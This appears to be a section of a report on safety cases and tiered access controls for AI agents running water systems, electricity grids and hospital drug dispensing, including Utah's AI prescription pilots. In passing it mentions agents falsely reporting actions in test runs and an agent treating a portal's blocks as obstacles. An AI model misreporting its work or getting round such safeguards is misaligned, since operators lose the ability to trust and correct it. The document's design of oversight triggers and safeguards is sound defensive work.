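Trial counts are only part of what an operator needs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the agent at the town's tank, the main claim might be that its commands will not flood the street or cut off the water supply. The argument could have four parts:

- The agent cannot move the level outside 2.5 to 3.8 metres. Engineers have inspected the envelope device and tested it at both limits.
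- Within those limits, a poor command wastes electricity but does not interrupt the supply. Flow calculations and past levels support this.
- Fewer than one command in 1,000 is poor. The agent has completed 3,000 trials without one.
- The crew can restore the supply by hand before the tank runs dry. Every crew has done so in a drill.

The third part is the weakest, for the reasons above. The case should still hold if the agent performs ten times worse than its record suggests, and it does here because the town's safety depends mainly on the other three parts. If it depended mainly on the third, the operator should continue to limit the agent to making recommendations.

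The team that wants to use an agent often writes the agent's safety case, and may look harder for evidence that the agent is safe than for problems. An engineer from outside the team should therefore try to refute the case, for instance by looking for a single fault that would both disable the envelope and mislead the crew.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses machine-readable safety cases to judge individual recommendations. Its evaluator's essential checks include whether the evidence is valid, whether the agent has the authority to act, and how the action would affect the process. The evaluator rejects any action that fails one of these checks, however good the diagnosis behind it. An agent that is unsure of the fault and decides to wait or call an engineer can pass. So far the framework covers one chemical reactor and one distillation column, and the paper states that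 passing is not permission to deploy.

### When access should fall

A safety case is valid only while its assumptions are true, so each assumption needs a trigger that lowers the agent's access if that assumption fails. CISA and its partners recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The triggers below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restoring access |
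|---|---|---|
| The model, prompt or tools change | Return to shadow running | Old cases replayed and enough new trials completed |
| The water level leaves the envelope, or the envelope rejects five commands in a row | Fallback takes over; agent may only read | Engineers find the cause and correct it |
| The agent takes an action nobody can explain, or reports one it did not take | Agent may only read | Engineers explain it and repeat the relevant tests |
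| The log or the independent gauge stops working | Agent sends no commands | Monitoring works again and staff have checked the gap |

A single rejected command is a reason to check the log. Five rejections in a row suggest that the agent has not understood the limit, and Joo and Kim ended a run at that point.

The broker should apply the triggers without waiting for a manager, but a person should decide when to restore access. Misra and colleagues follow a similar rule, under which an agent's authority may shrink during an abnormal situation, but a request from the model is not enough to expand it.

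Overly sensitive triggers cause unnecessary handovers, each of which can disturb the process, and staff may switch off a trigger that keeps interrupting them. The trigger for false reports would have removed the agent's access in at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs. At least two of those runs reached their target, so an operator who looked only at the chamber's readings would have seen no reason to intervene.

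## Electricity grids and water systems

A full water tank gives staff hours to correct an agent's mistake, but an electricity grid stores very little of what it delivers, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, their generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). If the frequency moves too far from normal, relays disconnect customers or power plants to protect the rest of the grid.

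### How a control room balances supply and demand

Grid operators forecast demand a day ahead and decide which power plants to start. During the day, software recalculates how much each plant should produce, typically every five minutes. Automatic generation control (AGC) corrects the remaining difference between supply and demand every few seconds, without human approval of its commands.

In North America, AGC works from a figure called the area control error (ACE). Slightly simplified,

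ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The frequency bias, B, is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much an area should adjust its generation when the grid frequency deviates from 60 hertz. An area with a B of −100 might plan to export 200 MW but export only 140 MW while the frequency is 59.98 hertz. The export shortfall contributes −60 MW to its area control error (ACE) and the low frequency contributes −20 MW, for a total of −80 MW. Automatic generation control (AGC) therefore raises the output of the area's power plants by about 80 MW.

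The matrix requires two people to approve each action by an agent on an H4 system, although AGC can move power plants without approval. It is fair to object to this difference, but engineers can check the AGC formula beforehand, as they can a relay's rule. An agent that changed B would make AGC respond wrongly to every later reading, so the matrix treats this as an A4 change and prohibits it at H4.

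### What AI does on the grid now

Grid operators have published more about using AI for forecasts and advice than for control, and it is often unclear whether they use a tool every day or are only trying it out. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, lists uses of machine learning in operations and planning. It says such systems "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations, which does not necessarily mean that a working system exists. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM, which coordinates the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., sets out five needs that operators must meet before AI can work for them in the long term, and expects the benefits to take time.

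RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* is more definite about live use.

| Use of AI | Stage | Advice or control |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring lines, predicting supply and demand | In use at some operators, according to RAND | Advice |
| Isolating faults | In use at some operators, according to RAND | Control |
| Adjusting heating and cooling in large buildings | Started in recent years, according to RAND | Control of customers' equipment |
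| Real-time recommendations to operators | Described by ERCOT as a possibility | Advice |
| Rapid modelling of a grid's possible states | Demonstration projects by national laboratories | Analysis |

Most of these appear to be single-task programs, not AI agents. Fault isolation, the clearest example of control, was automated long before AI agents existed.

A manager at Argonne National Laboratory told a conference covered by MeriTalk that the national laboratories' model has done calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. This figure describes only speed, not accuracy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also paying for tools to support operators in real time. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes headlines about a forecasting partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, and about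 a New York audit that warns of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

RAND's researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. In a separate working paper, they ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to slip as more operators got AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to those actions. Real operators might fare differently, but the result suggests a weakness in the matrix, which rates each agent only on its own actions and so would miss this problem. Operators in neighbouring control rooms would at least need to tell each other when an agent starts work and what it may do.

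EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, is working on a framework that will include autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use cases, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. It also plans an open-source assessment toolkit and templates for documenting risks. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including NERC, PJM, Microsoft and several large utilities. If they agree on the tiers, grid companies would have a better starting point than the illustrative matrix.

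### Five grid actions in the matrix

The table assumes an agent in a regional control centre, which ranks H4.

| Action | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading telemetry (live measurements) | A1 | T2 |
| Forecasting load | A2 | T3 |
| Recommending a switching plan | A2 | T3 |
| Adjusting voltage inside limits | A3 | T4 |
| Changing relay settings | A5 | Prohibited |

**Reading telemetry** requires T2 because live measurements are useful to an attacker. Operators should also keep screens that work without the agent. In February 2020, ransomware encrypted the screens at a US gas pipeline company but did not affect the controllers. The company still shut the pipeline down for about two days because staff could no longer monitor it, according to Hammer's newsletter, which summarises official reports on infrastructure attacks.

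**Forecasting load** carries risk because operators use the forecast to decide which plants to start, and some plants take many hours. If an agent forecasts a peak of 20,000 MW, operators add 1,500 MW in reserve, and demand reaches 22,000 MW, they will be 500 MW short. T3's envelope could be a conventional forecast that runs alongside the agent's, calls an operator if the two differ by more than 3%, and serves as the fallback. If scheduling software used the agent's forecast without anyone checking it, the agent would in effect be acting (A3) and would need T4.

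**Recommending a switching plan** needs T3 because a plan can look safe until something else fails. If three parallel lines each carry 400 MW and can each carry 700 MW, an operator can open one for repair, which leaves 600 MW on each of the others. But if one of those fails, the last line has to carry 1,200 MW. A separate program should therefore test the plan against each possible further failure before the operator sees it. Opening the wrong breakers can do a lot of harm. According to Hammer, the only confirmed cyberattacks that have cut power took place in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, when attackers opened breakers remotely and about 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours.

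**Adjusting voltage** on a 345 kV line might mean keeping it within 5% of 345 kV, between about 328 and 362 kV. If the line needs dozens of adjustments a day, T4's two approvers could approve them together as a schedule, like the daily pumping schedule at a waterworks. Conventional voltage regulators can continue to make fast corrections. At a small substation serving a few streets, the same adjustment is H2 and needs T3, so the agent could make it without approval.

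**Changing relay settings** is A5 rather than configuration (A4), because a relay is a protection function. An agent might raise a relay's limit from 1,000 to 1,300 amperes because the relay keeps disconnecting a line on hot afternoons. The line would then stay connected during a fault that could damage it. Lowering the limit to 700 could also do harm, because the relay would disconnect a healthy line and push its load onto others. As with controller logic, an agent may still draft new settings under T3.

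### Access rules written for people

North American grid companies must already control who can access their more important computers. NERC's *CIP-004-7* sets rules for staff and contractors with access to high-impact systems, and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. Its rules are written for "individuals", on the assumption that they have an identity, a personal history and a job they can lose. The right-hand column lists what could serve the same purposes for an AI agent.

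| Rule for people | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Confirm the person's identity | A private key of its own, in a registry that names the employee responsible for it |
| Check seven years of criminal history | Test results and past incidents for this exact model, prompt and set of tools, and a check on the supplier |
| Train before granting access, and again at least every 15 months | Tests on the site's procedures before access, and again after each change |
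| Compare access with authorisation records every quarter, and review privileges every 15 months | A daily automatic comparison, and a review whenever somebody connects a new tool |
| Remove remote access within 24 hours after employment ends | Cut-off by the broker within seconds |

The time limits are much too long for an agent. At one command every ten seconds, an agent could send 8,640 commands in the 24 hours a company is allowed for removing a former employee's access. A supplier that updates its model every six months would do so twice between training deadlines.

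No check on an AI agent fully replaces the criminal record check, which covers seven years of a person's behavior when nobody was testing them. An agent's record starts again whenever its model changes.

A company could read CIP-004-7 as requiring no check on an agent, because an agent isn't an individual, or as requiring a check only on the employee who runs it. Under either reading, an engineer who has passed her own checks could let an unchecked agent use her access.

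Other NERC standards apply more naturally to software. CIP-005 covers the boundary around control networks, CIP-007 covers the security of the computers inside it, and CIP-013 covers the risks from suppliers' products. A company could use them to limit an agent's connections, log its activity and question its supplier. But checks on software are usually designed for more predictable behaviour than an agent's.

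The next versions still focus on people. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 revised standards that make it easier for grid companies to run several virtual computers on one machine. They take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the revised CIP-004 extends training and background checks to the individuals who administer this shared equipment. An agent that administered the same equipment would raise the same question of interpretation as before.

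### Vendor access at low-impact sites

CIP-004-7 exempts companies that have only low-impact systems. Since April 2026, however, CIP-003-9 has required owners of low-impact systems to have ways to detect vendors' remote connections, disable them and spot malicious communications.

These rules fit a supplier's agent fairly well, even though NERC doesn't define "vendor". In *The Lighthouse*, Folkerth advises companies to treat non-employees as vendors unless they have passed the same screening and training as employees and work on company-managed equipment. An agent running on a supplier's servers would meet none of these conditions. An owner that treats the agent as a vendor must at least know when it is connected and be able to stop it.

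Companies must also permit only necessary traffic, and Folkerth warns that naming the protocol is not enough to justify a connection. They should explain what the connection is for, such as sending readings to the historian database at the control centre. Writing the same explanation for an agent would quickly show whether it needs to send commands.

The rules offer less protection against mistakes by a legitimate agent. A mistaken command is not malicious communication, and the equipment may carry it out before anyone notices and disables the connection. Most of the stricter rules for low-impact sites that FERC approved in March 2026 are not due until 2029, because NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives companies 36 months to comply.

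### What NERC has said about AI

NERC has treated AI mainly as one of several developments that its security standards must withstand. In a July 2026 talk, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, Buchanan (2026) listed AI with cloud computing and network intrusion among the risks against which NERC was evaluating the standards. This listing does not settle which real-time decisions an AI system may make. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, was no more specific when EPRI launched its framework. T&D World reports only that he called it critical to understand both the benefits and the risks.

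The roadmap, published in January 2026, focuses more on the gap in the rules below the medium rating. The American Public Power Association quotes its warning that a growing share of control equipment "plays a critical role in grid operations" but falls outside the rules for medium- and high-impact systems. This equipment includes low-impact systems and many newly registered solar, wind and battery sites. In *CIP Roadmap*, Georgoulis, who works for the Texas reliability organisation, also highlights the grid's increasing dependence on low-impact systems. An agent helping to run such sites would therefore work where NERC's rules are weakest.

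The roadmap proposes wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code sent to a phone. This also assumes that the user is a person. If an engineer gives an agent both the password and the codes, one stolen file may contain everything a thief needs. A signing key held in a separate chip would protect an agent's identity better. FERC notes that the roadmap does not set a fixed timeline for each recommendation.

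### Pumps, valves and chemicals

Waterworks are slower than grids, and most of their everyday actions rank lower. The table assumes a plant that serves one town.

| Action | Harm rank and class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tank levels | H2, A1 | T1 |
| Starting a pump within limits | H2, A3 | T3 |
| Closing a main valve within limits | H2, A3 | T3 |
| Changing the chlorine dose within limits | H3, A3 | T3 |
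| Rewriting the dosing program | H3, A4 | T4 |
| Switching off the cut-off for excess chlorine | H3, A5 | Prohibited |

A valve needs a limit on how fast it closes, because water in a long pipe is heavy and cannot stop at once without a jump in pressure. Engineers estimate the jump by multiplying the water's density, the speed of the pressure wave and the change in the water's speed. For water moving at 1.5 metres per second and a wave that travels at 1,000, this gives

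1,000 × 1,000 × 1.5 = 1.5 million pascals, or 15 bar

on top of the normal pressure, which could burst a main built for 16 bar. In a pipe 3 kilometres long, the wave takes 6 seconds to reach the far end and return. A valve that takes much longer than that to close causes a smaller jump. The operating envelope could require at least a minute, or the owner could fit a valve motor that cannot turn any faster. An agent that knew only which valves it may open and close could send a permitted command and still flood a street.

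Chemical dosing ranks higher than pumping because wrongly dosed water may reach customers before anyone notices the error. If the dosing pump can deliver enough of a chemical to poison a whole town, the system is H4 and each change by an agent needs T4. A pump too small to deliver that much lowers the rank, because an agent can't make it bigger. Protection functions such as cut-offs never lower a rank, because an agent might switch them off.

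Too little disinfectant is also dangerous, though it harms people more slowly. An agent told to save chemicals might keep the dose near the bottom of its permitted range, so engineers should set the lower limit as carefully as the upper one.

### Aliquippa, Muleshoe and the attacks of 2026

Attackers have reached water utilities' controls without AI agents because the utilities lacked basic access control. In November 2023, an intruder got into a controller at a booster station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that pumps water to two townships. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. According to Hammer, CISA counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. The US government attributed the attacks to a group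 affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, a guessable password was the only barrier to a vendor-run control screen. A water tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's summary of the US Treasury's account. An independent limit on the tank's level might have prevented the overflow even after the password failed. According to Hammer's reading of the official record, no cyberattack has yet caused contaminated water to reach an American tap.

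The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in May 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed default passwords, some used one login for the whole staff, and some had not removed former employees' access. The figure is more than two years old and covers only the systems EPA inspected, not all of the roughly 50,000 US community water systems. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that EPA also tried to require basic security measures from water utilities, but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

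The attacks of summer 2026 suggest that many of these weaknesses remain. On 30 July, CISA (2026) warned of a significant increase in attacks on controllers at water utilities of all sizes. Attackers had locked operators out of their equipment, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems in at least 12 states that month. CISA said publicly that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, although some households evidently had to boil their water.

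Many of the exposed controllers were connected to mobile network modems, some of which were missing from the utilities' records because a vendor or contractor had installed them. An undocumented modem would also let intruders bypass the safeguards around an agent, because the broker and the permission service check only the commands that pass through them.

NSA (2026) warned in August that attackers were targeting Siemens controllers in water, energy and other sectors with AI-generated scripts. The scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, so utility staff who are used to an agent polling their controllers could mistake an intruder's script for the agent. A registry of approved agents would help them tell the two apart.

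### Two staff and no IT department

Hammer notes that remote connections let a crew of two run a plant that once needed six. But two people who each work 40 hours a week cover at most 80 of its 168 hours. If they always work together, both are on duty for only 40 hours, so T4 approvals, which need both of them, would be possible less than a quarter of the time. Operating pumps and valves doesn't require T4 approval, but changing the dosing program does, and that change can wait until both are there.

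A utility whose staff all share one login has to replace it with separate accounts before it can adopt even T1. Separate accounts cost little where the equipment supports them.

T2 needs a permission service and a broker. A small utility would probably have a supplier maintain them, and that supplier might serve 200 towns. An account that could change the dose in all of them would be H4, even though no single town is. The supplier should therefore give each town's agent its own account, with no access to other towns. It should also install updates in a few towns first, because a faulty new model could make the same mistake everywhere.

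The operating envelope for T3 can be a small separate controller that enforces a few limits and needs little attention once engineers have tested it. It should be in the town's own pump house, where the supplier can't change it remotely. Either employee can learn to cut the agent off with a switch that disconnects its cable. At night the broker has to cut the agent off automatically and phone one of the employees.

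The fallback is the hardest part of T3. Two people running a plant by hand around the clock would each have to work 84 hours a week, which they might manage for a few days. They need conventional automation to fall back on, and a clean copy of the controller's program in case an attacker or an agent has altered the version in use. CISA recommends keeping one, but somebody at the utility also has to know how to load it.

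A small water utility may be tempted to leave an agent in charge of its treatment plant overnight, with no staff on duty. If chemical dosing fails at 11 p.m. and nobody notices until the first employee arrives at 7 a.m., customers may have drunk improperly treated water for hours. The alarm therefore has to wake a person through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent.

All this could prevent the utilities with the least expertise from using a tool that might help them most. An agent could spot a leak, a failing pump or a controller that still has its factory password for a town that has two employees and no specialist. The agent would only have to read and advise, which needs T1 and T2 at H2. It could work from a copy of the plant's data and message the staff, while the existing controller keeps running the pumps.

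CISA directs utilities to EPA's technical assistance programme for the water sector. A member of the public asked FERC to recommend a federal task force to develop shared security services for small electricity companies, but FERC declined because the request was outside the scope of its rulemaking.

CISA's immediate advice is to take controllers off the internet, replace default passwords and accept remote connections only from known devices. A utility should do all three before it connects an agent, because limiting the agent's permissions achieves little while the controller still accepts commands from unknown devices.

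## Hospital drug dispensing and medical devices

A wrong drug dose can kill a patient within minutes, so in hospitals a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse usually all handle a dose before the patient receives it. AI agents could help each of them, but an agent that took over more than one of their jobs would remove a check.

### A dose from order to infusion

Suppose a doctor uses the hospital's ordering software to order a drug that has to run slowly into a patient's vein. The software may warn her of an allergy or a conflict with another drug. A pharmacist checks the order. A nurse then goes to the ward's dispensing cabinet, a set of locked drawers that a computer opens once the pharmacist has approved the order. At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug, and software compares both with the order. She then sets the dose on an infusion pump.

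Every step in the table has the infusion pump's harm rank, H3.

| Step | What an agent could do | Existing check | Class and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Draft the order | Doctor's signature, software warnings | A2, T2 |
| Pharmacist check | Compare the order with test results and other drugs | Pharmacist's decision | A2, T2 |
| Dispensing cabinet | Open the drawer for an approved order | Cabinet's list of approved drugs | A3, T3 |
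| Bedside scan | Point out a mismatch | Barcodes, nurse | A2, T2 |
| Infusion pump | Adjust the rate within fixed limits | Pump's dose limits, nurse | A3, T3 |

These checks can all miss the same error if they use the same record. Suppose a five-year-old weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, but somebody has recorded 44 kilograms. An agent drafts an order for 10 milligrams per kilogram, which comes to 440 milligrams instead of 200. A second agent checks the order against the same record and finds nothing wrong. The barcode scan passes too, because the drug matches the order. A pharmacist might notice that 44 kilograms is a lot for a five-year-old, and a reading from a scale would show the correct weight.

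Clinical notes are another shared source. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) describes AI tools that listen to appointments and draft the notes. At one health centre, participating staff spend 30% less time on documentation, even though the software only writes drafts. But if a draft leaves out an allergy and the doctor signs it, every agent that later reads the note will miss the allergy too.

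### The cabinet's override

Dispensing cabinets have an override that lets a nurse take certain drugs before a pharmacist has checked the order. Emergencies require it, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait five minutes for that check.

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used a drug cabinet's emergency override when there was no emergency. A 75-year-old patient needed a sedative before a scan. The nurse typed the first two letters of the brand name, Versed, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed the same letters and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

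Several safeguards were missing or failed. The override skipped the pharmacist's check, the imaging area had no barcode scanner, and the nurse missed the warning on the vial. Nobody monitored the patient's breathing after the injection. If the cabinet had required five letters of a drug's name, the search would at least have distinguished the two drugs.

In the matrix, using the override is an A5 action because it disables the pharmacist's check, and A5 is prohibited at H3. An agent has little need for the override, since the person who takes the drug out of the cabinet can press the button. An agent told to get a drug quickly might also treat the missing approval as an obstacle, as the agent in the Medicare portal did with its blocks. It would be more useful for an agent to read the cabinet's log, which requires only T2, and alert a pharmacist whenever a drug taken by override doesn't match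 the patient's orders.

### Warnings that staff dismiss

Doctors can override most of the warnings in their ordering software. Published override rates range from about half to more than 90%, depending on the hospital and the type of warning. Many of these overrides are reasonable, since a warning about combining two drugs may be irrelevant to a patient who has taken both for years. But suppose a doctor sees 50 warnings a day, only one of which matters. If she dismisses 45 at random without reading them, she has a 90% chance of dismissing the important one.

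An agent that added its own warnings could make this worse, even if it were usually right. It could instead suggest which warnings the hospital should drop. It should not drop them itself, because that would change the configuration (A4) for every patient in the hospital. The system would then rank H4, and the matrix prohibits A4 at H4.

### Soft and hard dose limits

Modern infusion pumps contain a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits set by the hospital's pharmacists. If a nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, but the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. If the dose is above a hard limit, the pump does not accept it.

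The example below is illustrative arithmetic about an invented drug and is not clinical guidance. The library sets a soft limit of 15 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 25. The patient weighs 80 kilograms, and each millilitre in the bag contains 100 units. For an order of 12 units per kilogram per hour, the pump rate is

12 × 80 ÷ 100 = 9.6 millilitres an hour

| Dose entered | Pump rate | Result |
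|---|---|---|
| 12, as ordered | 9.6 mL/h | The pump runs |
| 21, with the digits swapped | 16.8 mL/h | Soft limit: the nurse must confirm |
| 120, with a decimal point missing from 12.0 | 96 mL/h | Hard limit: the pump refuses |
| 12, but the patient needs only 6 | 9.6 mL/h | The pump runs |

An infusion pump's drug library, which sets dose limits for each drug, catches a tenfold dosing error. It misses a dose that is within those limits but wrong for the patient, because it has no information about what the patient needs. It also fails if somebody selects the wrong drug, since the pump then applies that drug's limits. Many pumps can run without the library.

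Every soft limit on a pump should be a hard limit for an agent, so that the agent cannot override it by pressing "confirm". An agent that chose a wrong dose might confirm it because of the same error. The nurse can still confirm after looking at the patient. The agent should also have no access to the mode that runs the pump without its drug library, or to the H4 server that distributes the library to thousands of pumps.

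### Automated insulin delivery

Some people with diabetes already rely on software that changes a drug dose without anyone approving the change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A controller predicts the glucose level and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill, so adjusting the pump is an A3 action on an H3 system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for these controllers in 2019. It placed them in device class II with special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence, specify which sensors and pumps may connect, and secure the communication between them. It must also show that treatment remains safe when a connection fails. In a typical system, the pump then returns to a preset background rate.

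These requirements resemble those of T3, which include an envelope and a tested fallback. They work well partly because the controller is more predictable than a language-model agent. A more cautious design would let the agent suggest new settings to the patient's doctor and leave the five-minute corrections to the controller.

### Who may prescribe, and what counts as a device

US states decide who may prescribe and dispense drugs. To prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, a prescriber must also register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. To sign these prescriptions electronically, she needs two proofs of identity, such as a password and a hardware token, and may not share either. An agent can therefore draft such a prescription but can't lawfully sign it. The electricity grid's CIP-004-7 standard is less clear, because it doesn't specify whether an engineer's clearance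 covers the agent she runs.

Device law has a larger gap. Infusion pumps and insulin controllers are medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded administrative software, many patient record systems and some decision support software from the definition. Decision support software for health professionals can be excluded if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that drafts orders and shows its reasons might therefore need no FDA review, but the experiments on human approval suggest that many people accept a machine's suggestion without checking the reasons.

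It is also unclear how far the FDA will regulate software that prescribes drugs. The agency declined to comment on Utah's prescription pilot, saying the issue fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the state or later require authorisation.

### Utah's automated renewals

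Utah lets an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, at $4 per renewal. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for companies that test new technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), signed in October 2025, sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the label on her medicine. The system compares the label with records from Surescripts, a prescription network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines,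 it sends a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI system; otherwise a physician decides.

The Surescripts check is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on what the patient says or photographs. The contract also forbids new prescriptions, changes to treatment and controlled drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company left out injectable drugs. But the permitted list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause fatal bleeding, so the service ranks at least H3.

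Human review decreases in three phases. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose software has written new prescriptions for acne creams and gels in Utah since October 2026.

| Physician review | Doctronic, under its contract | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
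| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Nolla's acne software chooses the treatment, which Doctronic's software may not do. Mistakes by Nolla's software are still likely to be milder, because it may prescribe only eight drugs, all applied to the skin. Ranking the two services by autonomy alone would put Nolla's above Doctronic's, even though Doctronic's renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

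As long as a physician approves every Doctronic renewal, the AI only recommends (A2), which needs T2 at H3. In the third phase, the AI acts by itself (A3), which needs T3. The list of drugs and the limit on days could serve as the operating envelope, but only if something outside the AI enforces them. Pharmacists are a further check because they can send any renewal to a physician.

News accounts of the phases differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the contract specifies 250 patients in total. If each patient renewed only one drug, that would average 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs, and many drugs might have no reviewed cases. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the contract requires a review of every case.

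### What the pilot has found

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The study, which the company's founders co-wrote, did not test renewals. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, but the gap might also mean that the researchers defined a matching plan loosely.

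The first five months of the pilot did. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the cases passed to them overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, that makes

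- about 65 renewals that the first physician accepted,
- about 7 for which the physician wanted more information,
- about 19 that the AI was right to pass on,
- about 9 that it could have renewed.

The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors. That figure appears to count a renewal as appropriate if either the first or the second reviewing physician accepted it, so the 91% is a better guide to how one physician would have decided. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair standard for judging the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI or the clinicians are right. The physicians judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention her failing kidneys, the AI and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal.

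Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures, obtained by Utah journalists, that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. That is just over 2% if they reviewed every completed renewal. A flag doesn't mean the patient was injured, and the company reports no adverse events, though it may never hear about a patient who goes to hospital elsewhere.

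Reviewers checking a monthly sample would find such problems slowly. Six hundred renewals in nine months is about 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain about seven. If 2% of renewals raise a safety concern, reviewers would find one roughly every seven months.

Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, object that public documents don't show that the AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some of the drugs it renews, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records, and weighed the advantages against the information clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison matters because a doctor who renews a prescription without opening the record is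 no safer than an AI that can't open it. The State of Utah has since listed better record access among its improvements to the pilot.

Outsiders have also tried to manipulate the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that a security test found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops kept controlled drugs out of reach. Those stops matter most against patients who want to misuse the service, because no answer they give the AI can add an opioid to the list of available drugs.

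### The dispute over oversight

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the service was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board worried mainly about what would come after it. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective.

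The state has since started an outside evaluation and removed at least one drug from the list. It also consulted the board before approving Nolla, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI, a second renewal service approved in October, needs written permission before it reduces human oversight, according to HealthDay. Requiring permission is closer than using a fixed patient count to the rule that a person should decide when an agent gets more access.

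Prescriptions from Nolla carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Doctronic also uses a named prescriber, and its contract protects that clinician from discipline for acting solely in that role. An investigator who relied on the name would be misled about who made the decision, much as if an agent had worked under an engineer's login. Doctronic's label for pharmacists partly addresses this, and its contract requires a log of every decision.

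### Delay and wrong action

Refusing to let software act can also harm patients. KCUR cites a projection that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of the blood thinner apixaban may have a stroke, though one who has started to bleed may die if the AI renews it. A safety record that lists only wrong renewals omits the harm to patients who run out of their medication.

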